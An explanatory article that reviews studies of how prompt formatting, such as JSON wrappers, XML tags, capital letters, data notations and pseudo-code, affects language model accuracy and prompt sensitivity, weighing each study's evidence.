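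The JSON wrapper instructed Microsoft's Phi-4 to return a single JSON object without Markdown, a common notation for formatting text. Phi-4 nevertheless began 85.3 percent of its replies with a code fence, the three backticks that open a block of code in Markdown. The scoring program could extract an answer from only 2.8 percent of the replies, and it counted the rest as wrong whatever they contained. It marked 0.7 percent of all replies as correct.

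If the best wrapper on the same task gave an accuracy of 0.770 and a parseability of 0.997, the indices would be:

```
FSI = 0.770 − 0.007 = 0.763
PSI = 0.997 − 0.028 = 0.969
```

These are Phi-4's averages over the seven tasks. The PSI shows that the program could hardly read the replies in the worst wrapper, so the FSI of 0.763 doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost much of its ability. Across all models, tasks and wrappers, ten extra points of parseability went with about eight extra points of accuracy.

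Qwen-2.5-72B had an average FSI of 0.024 and a PSI of 0.003, so the choice of wrapper hardly mattered for this model. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B fell in between, at 0.554 and 0.221. Four models are too few to explain the differences, and all of them were at least a year and a half old when the paper came out. Qwen was both the steadiest and by far the largest, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of training.

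Some of the measured sensitivity probably comes from the set-up. Mehta cut every reply off after 24 tokens, which is very little for the wrapper that asks for reasoning before the answer. The code fence cannot explain all of Phi-4's unreadable JSON replies, because 14.7 percent of its JSON replies had no fence, yet the program could read only 2.8 percent. Prompt length is an unlikely explanation, because Mehta padded the prompts with blank space to bring their lengths closer together, and the average FSI was almost the same for the prompts whose lengths matched best.

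Such failures are an artefact if the aim is to measure Phi-4's knowledge of science, because an unreadable reply gives no information about it. But for a company whose software needs JSON, they are real failures even if the answer inside the reply is right. The company can fix them more easily with a line of code that strips the fence, or with constrained decoding, than by looking for a better symbol.

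### What a stable average hides

Better marking makes average scores much steadier, but the answers to individual questions still change. Hua and colleagues had three students mark the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Only 73 percent of the questions got the same verdict under every template. The share was 86 percent on ARC-Challenge and 52 percent on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The team reads this as proof that templates hardly matter. That is fair when comparing averages, and the measure is strict, since one different verdict among the 12 counts as disagreement. But a user usually has one question and one prompt, and for roughly a quarter of the questions the choice of template could determine whether the answer was right.

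A model's average score can stay the same across templates even when its answers change, because the changes can cancel out. Suppose a test has two questions. With template 1, the model gets the first right and the second wrong, and with template 2 it does the reverse. It scores 50 percent with both templates, so the spread is zero, even though both answers depend on the template.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, had designed a measure for this. For each question, it takes every pair of prompts and averages the difference in their results:

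```
S   = sum over pairs of |Y(p_i) − Y(p_j)| / number of pairs
PSS = average of S over all questions
```

*Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the two-question test, *S* is 1 for both questions, and the PromptSensiScore (PSS) is also 1. Twelve prompts form 66 pairs. If 11 prompts lead to the right answer and one does not, 11 of the 66 pairs differ, so *S* is 0.17. If six prompts lead to the right answer and six do not, 36 pairs differ and *S* is 0.55.

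Of the eight open models that Zhuo and colleagues tested, Llama3-70B was the steadiest, though size made little difference within the Qwen1.5 family. Adding solved examples to the prompt made models steadier, and the first example helped most. Models were also steadier where they gave the right answer a higher probability. This fits the way a model picks tokens, since a small shift leaves an answer with a probability of 0.95 in front, but almost any change to the prompt can swap two answers at 0.51 and 0.49. It would also explain why verdicts changed so much more often on GPQA than on school science.

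Sadrieh (2026) found something similar in a recent thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, which split the variation in results by source. On average, 54 percent of the variation came from the combination of a particular phrasing with a particular question, and on some tasks more than 70 percent did. A template was rarely the best or the worst for all questions. Searching for the best template can therefore raise the average score slightly while making some answers worse.

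Training may reduce this variation more. Sadrieh fine-tuned models on several phrasings of each task and found that, for 57 percent of the trainable parameters, at least two phrasings pushed the value in opposite directions. When applied to the whole model, methods that resolve these conflicts nearly halved the variation for individual questions, with little loss of accuracy.

### How much of the effect is real

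One measure avoids marking altogether. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, compared how probable a model's reply is under different versions of the same prompt. Take *N* prompts *x* with the same intent, and let *y_j* be the model's reply to *x_j*, with a length of *L_j* tokens. The sensitivity for this set of prompts is:

```
ψ = 1 / (N(N − 1)) · sum over i and j of (1 / L_j) · | log( P(y_j | x_i) / P(y_j | x_j) ) |
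```

POSIX is the average of ψ over a dataset. If the reply "B" has a probability of 0.9 under one prompt and 0.3 under another, the term for this pair of prompts is log 3, or about 1.1. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so a program can't misread it.

On MMLU, changing the template gave the eight models in the study POSIX values between 0.81 and 1.67, which means the probability per token changed by a factor of two to five in a typical comparison. Spelling mistakes had much smaller effects, with values from 0.07 to 0.53. On open-ended requests, templates mattered less than on MMLU, and rewording the request had the largest effect for most models. Adding one solved example often greatly reduced sensitivity to the template. It cut the template value for Mistral-7B from 1.22 to 0.20, but the value for the chat-tuned version only fell from 1.46 to 1.39.

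So layout changes a model's probabilities, regardless of how its answers are marked. But the measure doesn't distinguish changes that matter from those that don't. A model that switches from "B" to "The answer is B" gets a high value even though its answer is the same.

The evidence suggests that most of the very large swings in average scores come from how answers are graded. Where Hua and colleagues applied both grading methods to the same models and questions, using the judge removed nearly 90 percent of the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 98 percent for Gemma-2. Mehta's results are similar for replies that have to follow a strict form. Formatting still has a smaller effect, mainly on single answers, and most of all where the model is unsure. The lookup test of Su and colleagues is a plausible example of a larger real effect, because the separator there helps the model distinguish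 one item from the next, as it would help a human reader.

### Newer models

Most of these experiments used models that are now two or three years old. Even then, stronger models tended to be less sensitive to formatting. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), a 2024 comparison of plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML found that no format was always best and that GPT-4 was less sensitive to the choice than GPT-3.5.

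The most recent models appear in work from Meta. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, changed the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways that should not affect the answer. One group of changes, which they call padding, is pure formatting: five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the beginning and end of the prompt. Another group changes the words themselves, for example with typing errors or missing small words. The table gives the loss in percentage points from the most harmful change in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks:

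| Model | Padding | Changes to words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.77 | 9.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.87 | 6.49 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.41 | 7.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.65 | 7.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.61 | 9.42 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that the leading commercial models are about as sensitive to prompt changes as smaller open ones. Their results support this for changes to words but not for padding, which lowered GPT-5's score by less than a point and Llama-3.1-8B's by more than twenty. The test also added many typing errors, since each word had a 50% chance of getting one by default.

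The team also divided the variation in results into two parts. One comes from questions that are hard or easy under every version of the prompt, and the other from questions whose result changes with the version:

```
Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question
```

The second part was roughly half of the total for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Because the total is small, a share of about a quarter can mean that only six questions in a hundred depend on the prompt. For example, a model might get 90 of 100 questions right under every version, get 4 wrong under every version, and be right half the time on the other 6. Its total variance is 0.93 × 0.07, or 0.065. The 6 changeable questions contribute 0.06 × 0.25, or 0.015, which is 23 percent of the total.

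Even this may be too high, because the team ran each version only once. A model can give different answers to an identical prompt, and with a single run, those random changes look like effects of the prompt. In Mehta's experiment, which used older models, five runs of the same prompt produced more than one answer in 42 percent of cases.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 date from 2025, and none of these experiments includes a model released in 2026. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, which is not how people use it for hard questions. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step before answering in a separate test, its accuracy improved, but changes to words still lowered it by 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 without the reasoning. Users of these two models have more to gain from correcting typing errors than from adding or removing quotation marks and blank lines around the prompt.

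## Tags, markup and emphasis

Tags, headings and capital letters differ from stray punctuation because people add them on purpose, hoping for better answers. The companies that make the models recommend some of them and give reasons, several of which researchers have tested in the past year.

### What the model makers advise

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the current guide to its Claude models, recommends XML tags for prompts that mix instructions, background, examples and changing input. XML is a notation that encloses text between two named tags, such as `<letter>` and `</letter>`. Anthropic says that giving each kind of content its own tag "reduces misinterpretation".

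Suppose someone pastes a letter into a prompt and asks for a one-sentence summary, and the letter ends with "Please answer in detail". Tags around the letter make it clear that this request comes from the letter's author, not the person who wants the summary. If this is how tags help, they should help most where a model could confuse one part of the prompt with another, and very little in a short prompt with a single request.

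A tag such as `<contract>` draws on the general convention of tags and the ordinary meaning of its name, and the name is not a secret command. On an older page about tags, Anthropic told developers that there are no "canonical 'best' XML tags" that Claude was trained with. It advised them to choose names that fit the content and to use those names in the instructions, for example by asking about "the contract in `<contract>` tags".

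OpenAI recommends a combination of Markdown and XML. Markdown headings and lists mark the sections of a prompt and show their hierarchy, while XML tags show where a document begins and ends. OpenAI adds that headings can make a prompt easier for developers to read, a benefit that does not depend on the model. *GPT-5 for Coding*, OpenAI's tip sheet for an earlier model, also suggested XML-like syntax and warned about vague or conflicting instructions.

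Google tells developers that the order, labels and delimiters of a prompt can affect the quality of the response, and offers a template with tags such as `<CONSTRAINTS>`. In *Prompt design strategies*, a guide to its Gemini models, Google advises using the same tags, spaces and line breaks in every solved example, because the model copies the format of its answer from them. Anthropic similarly says that removing Markdown from a prompt can reduce the Markdown in the reply. Both pieces of advice make sense, since a model tends to continue a text in the same style.

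None of the three companies recommends capitals for emphasis. Anthropic advises against strong language with two of its older models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. These respond more to the system prompt than their predecessors did, so a line such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." can make them use the tool too often. Anthropic suggests "Use this tool when..." instead. It also recommends giving a reason rather than just writing "NEVER use ellipses". Its improved version explains that software will read the answer aloud and cannot pronounce an ellipsis, and Anthropic says Claude can generalise from such an explanation. The improved version also drops the capitals, and Anthropic gives no figures that separate the effects of the two changes.

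Google warns against flattery, emotional appeals and "artificial pressure". According to Google, threats of terrible consequences sometimes helped the first generation of models, but they no longer help and often make the results worse. Neither Google's guide nor OpenAI's mentions capitals. Anthropic does not strictly follow its own advice. One of its sample prompts contains "NEVER output a series of overly short bullet points", and another contains "MUST read the file before answering".

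The guides contain no measurements of how much tags or headings help, and OpenAI and Google tell developers to test their own prompts. The guides' formatting advice also goes out of date. For example, Anthropic offers a long block of instructions against excessive Markdown, but warns that it can remove useful structure from the answers of Claude Fable 5.1, which already uses less formatting.

### Whether tags keep items apart

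*PromptPack* (Koralewski, Barlier and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of tags in a system at the advertising firm Teads that labels the titles of online ads by topic, sentiment, style and other attributes. The instructions take up about 8,500 tokens. When the firm sent one title at a time, they made up 94 percent of the input it paid for. The team therefore put up to 20 titles into one prompt, which created the risk that words from one ad would affect the labels of the next.

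To prevent this, the team wrapped each title in a numbered `<item>` tag. For comparison, it replaced the tags with a plain numbered list and left the other instructions unchanged. It then used the labels to predict which of 10,000 ads people had clicked on, and scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that the predictor ranks a random clicked ad above a random unclicked one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

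With 20 titles per prompt, the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, scored 0.609 both with and without XML tags. For the three larger models, the differences were within the test's normal variation. All four models could therefore use a simple numbered list just as well as XML. The result doesn't mean that boundaries are useless, because a numbered list also shows where each title starts.

Tags did seem to help in one set-up. Koralewski and colleagues ran each batch three times with the titles in a different order, and kept only the labels that appeared in at least two of the runs. GPT-4.1-nano then scored 0.580 with the list and 0.654 with tags. They call the tags "absolutely critical" here, but the evidence is weak. To save money, they used only 500 titles for these runs, which by the usual formula gives an AUC of about 0.6 a margin of error of roughly ±0.05. With five runs instead of three, the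 gap shrank to 0.623 against 0.605. With three runs on GPT-4o-mini, the list did slightly better than the tags.

The runs with and without tags may also have differed in some other way. GPT-4.1-nano took 390 seconds to label a thousand ads with three runs when the prompt had tags and 100 seconds when it didn't, although both versions had taken 28 seconds in the main test. A few extra tags can hardly make a model four times slower.

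Koralewski and colleagues kept the tags anyway, to help a program match the labels to the right ads rather than to help the model understand the prompt. The model has to copy each item's number into its answer, so the program can match them even if the model skips an item or changes the order. They also decided against constrained decoding because strict schemas had lowered the AUC in an earlier experiment. Instead, a program repairs faulty JSON after the model has answered.

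### Four notations for the same information

Developers often have to choose a notation for a large body of reference material, such as a database description. In *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (2024), He and colleagues reported that formatting alone changed performance by up to 40 percent, and that GPT-4 varied less than GPT-3.5.

McMillan (2026), in *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 9,649 trials on 11 models. The main task was to turn a question about a shop's sales data into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. To do this, the model needed to know which tables the database contained and how they were connected. McMillan stored this description in four notations:

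- YAML, which shows structure mainly by indentation
- Markdown
- JSON
- TOON (Token-Oriented Object Notation), a recent format designed to save tokens

A program ran each query and compared the rows it returned, *A*, with the correct rows, *G*:

```
J(A, G) = number of rows in both A and G / number of rows in A or G
```

A query passed if *J* was at least 0.9. If the correct result has ten rows and the model's query returns nine of them and nothing else, *J* is 0.9 and the query passes. If it returns all ten plus two wrong ones, *J* is 10/12, or 0.83, and it fails.

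Average accuracy, when the models looked up the description in files, was 75.4 percent with YAML, 74.9 with Markdown, and 72.3 with both JSON and TOON. The differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.484). In other words, if the notation made no difference at all, about 48 percent of such experiments would still show gaps at least this large. The results for eight of the models, in percent, were:

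| Model | YAML | Markdown | JSON | TOON | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92 | 86 | 88 | 90 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86 | 84 | 88 | 83 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 83 | 85 | 83 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 78 | 78 | 76 | 76 | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84 | 72 | 73 | 75 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73 | 80 | 79 | 70 | 10.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58 | 71 | 51 | 63 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54 | 49 | 45 | 48 | 9.8 |

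McMillan concludes that formats matter more for open models than for the strongest commercial ones. That is probably right, but the smaller spreads may be noise. The test had only 100 different questions, and each model answered each question once per notation. If the four sets of answers were independent, chance would typically put about eight points between the best and the worst notation for a model that gets 80 percent right. The real figure is lower because the questions were the same each time, but the spreads of the top three models are still no evidence that notation affected their accuracy. The 20 points for Llama 4 Maverick are much harder to explain by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 doesn't fit the division between commercial and open models, since it is a small commercial model with a spread of 12 points.

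The average can also hide opposite preferences that cancel out. Maverick did best with Markdown, while another open model, Kimi K2, scored 82 percent with YAML and 71 with Markdown. A developer who uses one of these models may benefit from a quick test of different notations. But the choice of model made a larger difference than the notation. The three strongest models averaged 86.0 percent and the five open ones 64.6.

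The notation did affect how models read unclear questions. A customer's "state", for example, could mean the state in the customer's home address or the one in the address recorded with a purchase. With Markdown, 72 percent of the models chose one of these readings, but with YAML only 33 percent chose the same one. McMillan suspects that each layout makes different connections between tables stand out. The best models found the right reading with either notation. For the others, McMillan recommends writing down what "state" means, which would let the developer control the reading instead of only influencing it through notation.

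Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026), in *PromptResponse*, found similarly small differences for programming tasks. They gave GPT-4o the 164 Python problems in HumanEval, a well-known test, in five versions, and ran each one ten times. The original problems label their examples inconsistently: some use "Example:", others "For example:", and one "for examble:". Three versions put the same text into JSON, Markdown or YAML with consistent labels. For the fifth, a small model from Mistral AI rewrote the descriptions to make them clearer.

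| Version | Share of programs that passed all tests |
|---|---|
| JSON | 90.1% |
| Markdown | 89.0% |
| Original | 88.6% |
| YAML | 87.3% |
| Rewritten by a model | 74.8% |

Scores for the three notations and the untidy original were within three percentage points of one another, but rewriting the problems lowered the score by almost 14 points. GPT-4o failed all ten times on 18.3 percent of the rewritten problems, compared with 3.7 percent of the originals, probably because the small model changed or lost part of the task. Thureck and colleagues still recommend JSON and consistent formatting, partly because GPT-4o also answered the reformatted problems about 0.2 seconds faster. But they tested the versions one after another on a single evening, so changes in the load on OpenAI's servers could explain some of the difference in speed.

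### Why a smaller file cost more

Models that worked with TOON files used 38 percent more tokens on average than models that worked with YAML, even though the TOON files were about 25 percent smaller for the same content. This happened because the models searched the files with grep, a standard program that prints every line containing a given piece of text, instead of receiving all the content in the prompt.

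A simplified example shows the first part of the problem. Here is a table called "customer" in YAML:

```
customer:
  c_customer_id: text
  c_birth_year: number
  c_email_address: text
```

And here it is in a compact style like that of the TOON files:

```
TABLE customer COL c_customer_id text, c_birth_year number, c_email_address text
```

The second version is shorter, but a search for `c_birth_year` returns the entire table from it and only one short line from the first. TOON puts more on each line, so every successful search returns more text for the model to process. If the model needs two columns of a 30-column table, the search returns the other 28 as well.

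The other part of the problem is that TOON's notation was probably rare in the models' training data. It marks tables, columns and links with the keywords TABLE, COL and FK. To search a file, a model has to guess what its text looks like, and McMillan deliberately gave no hints. Some models therefore searched for patterns from more common notations, such as SQL's `CREATE TABLE` or a table name in quotation marks as in JSON, and had to search again when they found nothing useful. In the worst case, Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 16 searches with TOON for a question that took three with YAML.

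TOON's effect on token use depends on the model and the size of the database. Claude Opus 4.5 used about 1.37 times as many tokens with TOON as with YAML, whether the database had 10 tables or 1,000. For Haiku, the ratio rose from 1.14 with 10 tables to 2.12 with 1,000, because it made more searches as the database grew. DeepSeek-V3.2 used 10 percent fewer tokens with TOON.

The 38 percent figure compares average token counts, so the models that use the most tokens affect it most. Suppose one model uses 1,000 tokens with either notation, and another uses 20,000 with YAML and 30,000 with TOON. The ratios are 1.0 and 1.5, so the average increase per model is 25 percent. But the totals are 21,000 and 31,000, an increase of 48 percent. When McMillan averaged the ratios of the 11 models instead, the increase with TOON was 18 percent.

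Markdown used even more tokens, 60 percent more than YAML, although the models found what they needed on the first attempt. Its tables contain many bars and dashes, which grep returned along with the content. The extra token use disappeared when the prompt contained the whole description and the models had nothing to search. TOON might also do better in that setting, or with a few example searches in the system prompt. The models were as accurate with TOON as with JSON, so they could evidently understand it once they had found the right line.

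### What capitals do to attention

Dillitzer and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of capital letters. They changed only the case of letters in a prompt, then measured the share of attention that went to a chosen phrase and the accuracy of the answers. The study covered seven text models that answer directly, two that reason first, and four models that also accept images.

In all seven direct-answering models, a phrase in capitals drew more attention than the same phrase in normal type. In Qwen2.5-7B, capitals raised the phrase's share of attention by about two percentage points, and alternating capital and lowercase letters, as in "cArBoN", raised it by almost three. Capitalizing only the first letters of words, as in a title, had hardly any effect.

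More attention did not mean higher accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B, alternating letters drew the most attention but lowered accuracy by up to 2.88 points, while a phrase in capitals against a lower-case background raised it by 1.85 points. The largest changes in both directions were in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Capitals raised its accuracy from 29.6 to 44.4 percent on one benchmark, and alternating letters lowered it by up to 14 points.

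A gain of 15 points from capitals sounds like a strong argument for using them, but it depends on which words the team capitalised. They chose the phrase that the benchmark itself lists as the correct answer. A multiple-choice question in this style might look like this:

```
which gas do plants take in from the air to make sugar?
a) helium   b) CARBON DIOXIDE   c) neon   d) argon
```

When the correct answer is capitalised, a model that knows nothing about plants could still get the question right by picking the option that stands out. Dillitzer and colleagues chose to capitalise known answers so that they could study attention without first guessing which words matter. Accuracy fell when they capitalised everything except the answer, but they never capitalised only one wrong option. If the model then chose that option more often, the capitals would be acting as a hint rather than a reading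 aid. A user who needs the answer also can't capitalise it beforehand.

In a further experiment, the team gave Qwen2.5-7B 500 bland sentences and asked which single word had received its "primary focus". In normal type, the model named the chosen word 12.6 percent of the time. When only that word was in capitals, the figure rose to 93.0 percent. When the whole sentence was in capitals, it was 10.8 percent, so the effect depends on contrast. Anyone asked the same question about a printed sentence would also name the capitalised word, so the result doesn't prove that the model can observe its own attention.

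The two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and gpt-oss-20b, hardly reacted. Attention to the phrase rose by at most 0.23 points, and accuracy mostly stayed within half a point of its normal level. Dillitzer and colleagues believe that the written reasoning filters out the look of the text. That could explain why accuracy held steady, but not why attention did, because they report measuring attention before the model wrote its first token, and so before any reasoning. A difference in training or model design is a more likely cause. Two models are also too few to show that reasoning models in general ignore capitals.

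### Why more attention need not mean more obedience

"Attention" is a technical term here, and the everyday meaning of the word is misleading. It refers to the weighted mixing of information from earlier tokens, which a formula makes precise. Each token has a score *s*, a weight *a* and information *v*:

```
a_i    = exp(s_i) / sum of exp(s_j) over all tokens j
output = sum of a_i · v_i over all tokens i
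```

Because attention weights add up to one, a word can gain attention only if other words lose some. Suppose three words have equal scores, so each has a weight of 1/3. If capitals raise the score of one word by 0.69, its exponential doubles, and the weights become 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The other two words each lose a quarter of their weight. If those two words specify when a rule applies, the model now has less information about that condition.

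If all three words are in capitals and all three scores rise by 0.69, each weight is 1/3 again. Real models don't follow this arithmetic exactly. In Qwen2.5-7B, capitalising the entire text still raised the phrase's share by 1.16 points, only a little over half the gain from capitalising the phrase alone. Capitalising every rule in a system prompt removes much of the contrast that makes capitals work.

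The weight *a* determines how much of a token's information gets through, but not what that information is. This probably explains the damage from alternating letters, where the model drew more heavily on the phrase but had a worse version of it. A tokenizer has to break "cArBoN" into odd fragments, which the model has seen in few texts. Dillitzer and colleagues compared the internal vectors with those for normal type, using a similarity measure in which 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.50 for capitals and 0.34 for alternating letters.

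Later layers then have to turn the information into a next word. With the rule "NEVER mention the PRICE", more weight on "price" brings more information about prices into the calculation. Whether the model then avoids the subject depends on how it was trained to respond to prohibitions. A model could attend strongly to the rule and still break it.

Dillitzer and colleagues measured correct answers to questions, so their results can't show whether models follow a rule more often when it is in capitals. Testing that would require counting how often models keep and break the same rule with and without capitals, as researchers have done with differently worded rules for coding agents. Anthropic's advice to soften "CRITICAL: You MUST" suggests that forceful wording changes behaviour, at least in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. But "critical" and "must" are forceful in lower case too, so the capitals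 may not be the cause, and the effect was that the model used a tool when it should not have.

### Marks that no model has seen before

Capitals, bold type and italics have a conventional meaning that models can learn from ordinary text. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested whether emphasis still works when the mark is a random string of characters.

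The tests rely on a feature of language that linguists call focus. Stress can change what a sentence means:

- Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK.
- Mary only gave her TEACHER a book.

If Mary gave her teacher a book and nothing else, but also gave a book to a friend, the first sentence is true and the second is false. In other cases, which stress sounds right depends on the context. After the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" sounds natural and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" sounds odd. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs by hand, each with a context that makes one sentence better than the other, and tested 17 open models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters.

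The first experiment used eight familiar ways of marking stress, including capitals and the Markdown and HTML codes for bold and italics. For the second, Pasternak generated ten marks at random from the characters @, #, $, %, ; and :. Each mark stood before the stressed word and, in mirror image, after it:

- Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday.
- Lucy only swam $:#yesterday#:$.

There were three ways of testing a model. The first did not ask it anything about the sentences. Pasternak simply calculated how probable each sentence was as a continuation of the context *C*, and counted the pair as correct if the better sentence was more probable:

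```
log P(better sentence | C) > log P(worse sentence | C)
```

In the forced-choice test, the prompt contained both sentences, labelled A and B, and the model had to pick the better one. In the yes/no test, the prompt contained one sentence at a time, and the model had to judge whether it was acceptable. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time in all three tests.

With the familiar marks, all 17 models did better than chance when Pasternak compared probabilities. Small models did badly when asked directly, but some larger ones did better that way. The best result was 95.3 percent, from the largest Gemma 4 model in the forced-choice test. With the random marks, accuracy generally fell, but the probabilities still favoured the better sentence more often than chance in all 17 models. The larger models also stayed well above chance in the forced-choice test, but results in the yes/no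 test were close to chance.

Pasternak checked whether the models were just following a rule of thumb, such as that stress usually falls on nouns. Without the context, the larger models scored slightly above chance, so the sentences contain some clues of this kind. But scores were much higher with the context, which means the models connected the mark with the situation.

The random strings serve as a control because they have no established meaning. They still conveyed some of the emphasis, so part of the effect must come from the mark's position rather than the mark itself. Their lower scores show that familiarity also contributes. Pasternak argues that because models seldom write strings such as `$:#`, probability-based scores measure understanding less reliably for these strings. Consistent with this, forced-choice scores, which only require the model to read the strings, generally fell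 less than probability-based scores.

The result has two limitations. The scoring corrects for a model's preference for one label, so a pair can count as correct even if one of the replies is wrong. Suppose a model picks A with a probability of 0.9 when A is the better sentence and 0.8 when B is better. It would answer A both times, but the pair would count as correct because the model is slightly less likely to pick A when A is wrong. This is a sensible way to test whether a model has picked up a distinction, but a user would see only the replies, one of which would be wrong. The experiments also included no mark that normally plays a word down, such as round brackets, so they do not show whether the models treated the random strings as stress in particular or only as a sign that something about the word was important.

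The random marks also came with many clues to their meaning. They enclosed a word, with a mirrored beginning and end like many brackets and tags, and the context made clear which word deserved the stress. A model could work out the meaning of `$:#` from its position, as a human reader would. Position doesn't show that a random string means "answer in French" or "check every step", so for marks like that the model depends on a convention it has already learned or on an explanation in the prompt.

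## Pseudo-code: does the model follow it as a program?

Pseudo-code already has an established meaning for models because they see large amounts of program code in training, unlike random strings around a word, which get their meaning from their position. O'Reilly's *Pseudocode Prompting and SudoLang*, which promotes one of the invented prompt languages, says that text resembling code "triggers enhanced thinking, state tracking, and reasoning". This combines the claim that pseudo-code improves the answers with the claim that a model works through the steps roughly as a computer would. Both can be tested, but the second has been tested much better.

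### One task in two notations

Here is a small task in prose:

```
Decide whether the customer wants a refund. Answer "refund" or "other".

Message: The kettle leaks and I want my money back.
```

And here it is in the Python-like style that researchers have used most:

```
def sort_message(message: str) -> str:
    """Decide whether the customer wants a refund."""
    # look for a request for money back
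    if wants_refund(message):
        return "refund"
    else:
        return "other"
```

>>> sort_message("The kettle leaks and I want my money back.")
```

The first line gives the task's name and shows that it takes one piece of text and returns another. The text in triple quotes, called a docstring, explains the task in English, and the hash sign introduces a comment. The `>>>` comes from Python's interactive console, which prints the result on the next line.

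The second version could work better for reasons unrelated to code. It explains the task more than once, gives everything a descriptive name, and makes it clear that a short answer comes next. Python couldn't run it because `wants_refund` is undefined. The whole difficulty of the task is deciding whether someone wants a refund, and the model still has to make that judgment, just as it would with the prose version.

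### What the 2023 ablations found

In *Prompting with Pseudo-Code Instructions*, Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2023) rewrote the instructions for 132 tasks, including sentiment analysis, question answering and paraphrasing, in this style. They tested two models from CodeGen, a family with extra training on Python, and two from BLOOM, a more general family. The models had 2 to 7 billion parameters, and none had been trained to follow instructions as chat models are.

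Pseudo-code raised the weighted F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by 7 to 16 points out of 100. Across all tasks, it raised ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between a reply and the correct answer, by 12 to 38 percent. But the models did badly on these tasks with or without pseudo-code. The best model's score on another version of F1, which is close to the share of correct answers, rose from 27.8 to 44.3, while always giving the most common label would have scored 50.9.

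The paper is still worth reading for its ablations, experiments that remove one ingredient at a time. The team took the docstrings and comments out of the pseudo-code, and separately added them to the prose. These are the ROUGE-L scores for all tasks, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Model | Pseudo-code | Pseudo-code without comments or docstrings | Prose | Prose with comments and docstrings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
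| CodeGen 2B | 0.330 | 0.309 | 0.265 | 0.275 |
| CodeGen 6B | 0.354 | 0.335 | 0.257 | 0.275 |
| BLOOM 3B | 0.279 | 0.248 | 0.250 | 0.213 |
| BLOOM 7B | 0.297 | 0.269 | 0.247 | 0.266 |

Mishra and colleagues conclude that comments, docstrings and structure all contribute. This looks right for CodeGen, which still did clearly better with the bare code than with prose. For BLOOM, the English text inside the pseudo-code mattered more. Without it, the smaller BLOOM model did no better than with prose, and the larger one lost more than half of its advantage. A model evidently needs a lot of training on code before the code itself helps much.

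Looking like code was not enough to help. When the prompt contained only the function's first line and the input, CodeGen 6B scored 0.179, far below its score with prose. In prompts with two solved examples and no instructions, replacing a descriptive function name with `func` lowered the scores of all four models; CodeGen 6B's fell from 0.275 to 0.239. So part of the effect of pseudo-code comes from the ordinary English words in its function names.

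Another result makes it risky to apply these findings to chatbots. Adding two solved examples to the prose instructions cut CodeGen 6B's score from 0.257 to 0.089. In the replies, the team found that the models often wrote more examples instead of solving the task. Pseudo-code may have helped these models partly by showing them where the answer belonged, which modern chat models already learn in training. The team warned that the benefit might shrink in larger models, and it did not test a version with nonsense in place of the code syntax.

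### Gains that come from training

Much of the later evidence for pseudo-code concerns training rather than prompting. In *Training with Pseudo-Code for Instruction Following*, Kumar, Murthy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to take each request in ordinary prose and rewrite it as pseudo-code before answering.

The team fine-tuned a second copy of each model on the same tasks and answers without the pseudo-code. It also tested prompting alone, by giving each original model one solved example that used pseudo-code. The average scores on 12 tests, again out of 1, were:

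| Model | Prompting alone | Training without pseudo-code | Training with pseudo-code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Granite-8B-Code | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Training with pseudo-code raised scores on the instruction-following tests by 8 to 21 percent, in relative terms, over training without it. It particularly helped models follow complicated conditions. On instructions with conditions nested at least three deep, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which is still low. On instructions about answer length, three of the six models improved slightly and the other three got slightly worse.

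The comparison puts the prompted models at a disadvantage, because they had no instruction training. Even so, they beat the models trained with pseudo-code in four of six cases on IFEval, which tests only whether a model follows rules about wording and format. One low score in the table is also suspicious. Granite-3.1-8B, trained without pseudo-code, solved 2 percent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 16 percent before any fine-tuning, so something probably went wrong in its training or in the marking.

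The experiment has no control model trained to restate each request in plain English before answering, so the extra step of restating might explain some of the gain.

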